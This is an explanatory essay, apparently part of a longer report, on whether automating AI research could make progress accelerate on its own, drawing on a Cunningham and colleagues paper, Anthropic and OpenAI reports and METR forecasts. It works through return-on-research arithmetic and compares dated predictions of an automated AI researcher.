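Faster research produces better models, which can make research faster still. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this loop would become what they call a self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps accelerating even if the number of people and chips stops growing. Full automation of research wouldn't guarantee it, since the difficulty of finding new ideas may grow faster than AI's ability to find them.

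They measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score, and multiply three numbers:

- The return on research is the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research effort. Efficiency triples each year, meaning that a model of the same ability needs a third of the computing power to train. Research effort, counted as people and chips together, has also roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1.
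- The effect of efficiency on capabilities is about 6.5. An efficiency gain of 1% therefore adds about 0.065 ECI points.
- The effect of capabilities on research is how much more productive one extra ECI point makes research. Hardly any evidence exists for this number.

The loop sustains itself if the product exceeds 1. With the first two numbers fixed, one extra ECI point has to make research about 15% more productive for the product to reach 1, because 1 / 6.5 is about 0.15. At that threshold, a 1% gain in efficiency adds 0.065 ECI points, which raise research productivity by 1%, which leads to another 1% gain in efficiency.

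For a rough comparison, Cunningham and colleagues use the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in the spring. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out to about 9% per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). That is below the 15% needed, even though they consider the fourfold figure very likely too high.

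Feedback can matter a good deal below that threshold. At 9% per point the product is about 0.56, so an initial 1% gain in efficiency produces another 0.56%, then 0.32% and so on. The effect dies out, but the total is about 2.3%, more than twice the initial gain. To reach 15% per point, researchers would have to become almost 12 times as productive over the same 16 points. Anthropic's staff gave a factor of 12 in the October polls, but they were using a newer model that is presumably more than 16 points ahead, and METR gave those polls little weight.

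The result is sensitive to numbers that nobody knows well. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates of efficiency growth as high as tenfold a year, and an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training models. Putting these into the same formula changes the comparison:

| Assumption | Needed gain in research per ECI point | Estimated gain per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
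| Efficiency triples each year, and the fourfold gain applies to all research effort | 15% | 9% |
| Efficiency grows tenfold each year | 7% | 9% |
| Efficiency triples, and the fourfold gain applies only to people's third of the effort | 15% | 3% |

The acceleration would already be self-sustaining on the second line but far off on the third. The third is probably closer to how a laboratory works, because agents that help people write code don't increase the number of chips. Research effort may also be growing faster than Cunningham and colleagues assume. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. If effort grows faster and efficiency doesn't, the return on research is lower and the needed gain is higher.

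Two of the economists, Cunningham and Whitfill, work at METR. In a note on the paper (METR, 2026), they call the calibration "very loose" and present it as a first draft. They don't find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The gain per point has probably been rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

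An acceleration could also start and then stop. Suppose training needs two processes that each use half of the compute, and agents reduce one of them to almost nothing. Total compute falls by nearly half and then stays there until somebody improves the other process, which is Amdahl's law again. Agents may be best at improvements that a program can check quickly, such as making existing code run faster, but some of these have limited room for improvement. Code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that this kind of friction will keep progress closer to linear than exponential, with more repetition and waste as companies put more agents on a problem.

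### From an intern to an automated researcher

The argument that automated researchers are near starts from the length of tasks agents can complete. If agents now succeed at about half of week-long tasks, and the length they can handle at that success rate doubles every four months, it would reach about 16 weeks by March 2028. With the slower doubling time of seven months, it would reach about five weeks. Either length would cover many research projects.

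Anthropic adds that AI seldom advances through great insights. Ideas as important as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. In between, people make something larger, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Agents are already good at much of this. They also seem to be getting better at choosing the next step, at least in cases where researchers had chosen badly. Anthropic suggests that models may lack research taste for a time and then acquire it, as happened with explaining why a joke is funny.

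The case for a longer wait is that AI models are still weak at choosing problems and judging results. Anthropic itself says that large gaps remain when Claude has to choose goals, and when researchers had chosen well, its models' suggestions were usually worse than theirs. In more recent tests, teams used Claude Mythos 5.2 on difficult biology projects, and Anthropic's results, quoted by thezvi, describe "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as overrating the novelty of small variations on existing work. An agent with this fault can spend three months on an idea that a good supervisor would have dropped in the first week.

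The step to an automated researcher depends largely on whether models can learn judgment the way they learned to write code. A program runs or fails within seconds, so models can train on millions of attempts. But a research direction's value may take months to become clear, and even then people disagree about it. The step is therefore probably short for research that can be scored reliably, where agents have done well, and longer for open questions, where they have done badly.

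Anthropic argues that progress would speed up even if its models never acquired good taste, because people could spend most of their time on the small share of work that sets the direction. If that share were 5%, research could go up to 20 times as fast, by Amdahl's law. But this would require enough chips to run 20 times as many experiments, and people would have to judge the results 20 times as fast as they do now.

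The intern may also speed up work on the next goal. If research at OpenAI went 1.8 times as fast from September 2026, OpenAI would do about 32 months of work at the old pace in the 18 months to March 2028. With a 20% speedup, it would do just under 22.

### Dates and definitions

OpenAI's date of March 2028 is a target, and the company will presumably judge for itself whether it has met it. OpenAI's wording, a system under human supervision, is less demanding than Kahn's, a system that could set its own research questions. The available forecasts use other definitions again:

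| Who | What would have to happen | When |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (target) | an automated AI researcher works under human supervision | March 2028 |
| Jack Clark of Anthropic, May 2026 | an AI system could build its own successor autonomously | 60% by the end of 2028 |
| METR's simple model, cited by IFP in August 2026 | AI automates over 99% of AI research and development tasks | 2032 |
| Experts in a METR study, August 2025 | effective computing power grows three times as fast | 20% by 2029 |
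| Superforecasters in the same study | the same | 8% by 2029 |

Only METR's forecasts come from outside the companies. The model that gives 2032 is simple and extends existing trends, so any uncertainty about those trends also applies to its forecast. The 2025 study is old for this field, and its participants had not seen the 2026 agents. Superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting competitions, were more doubtful than the experts.

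The 2028 and 2032 dates do not necessarily conflict. If an agent did 90% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research could go at most ten times as fast. At 99%, the limit would be a hundred times. OpenAI could reasonably call the 90% system an automated researcher years before any system met METR's definition.

The forecast about effective computing power is about how automation would affect progress. Effective computing power is the computing used to train a model multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. According to Cunningham and colleagues' paper, training computing grows four- to fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold. For effective computing power to grow three times as fast without faster growth in chips, algorithms would have to improve five to six times as fast as they do now. The forecast's low probabilities are therefore little evidence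 about whether an automated researcher will exist by 2029. IFP also considers it possible that full automation would only allow progress to continue at its current rate.

Companies or governments could also delay the target deliberately. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support international work on ways to pace automated AI development. OpenAI says it will slow or stop if it can't make its systems safe enough, and it has already paused some training for that reason.
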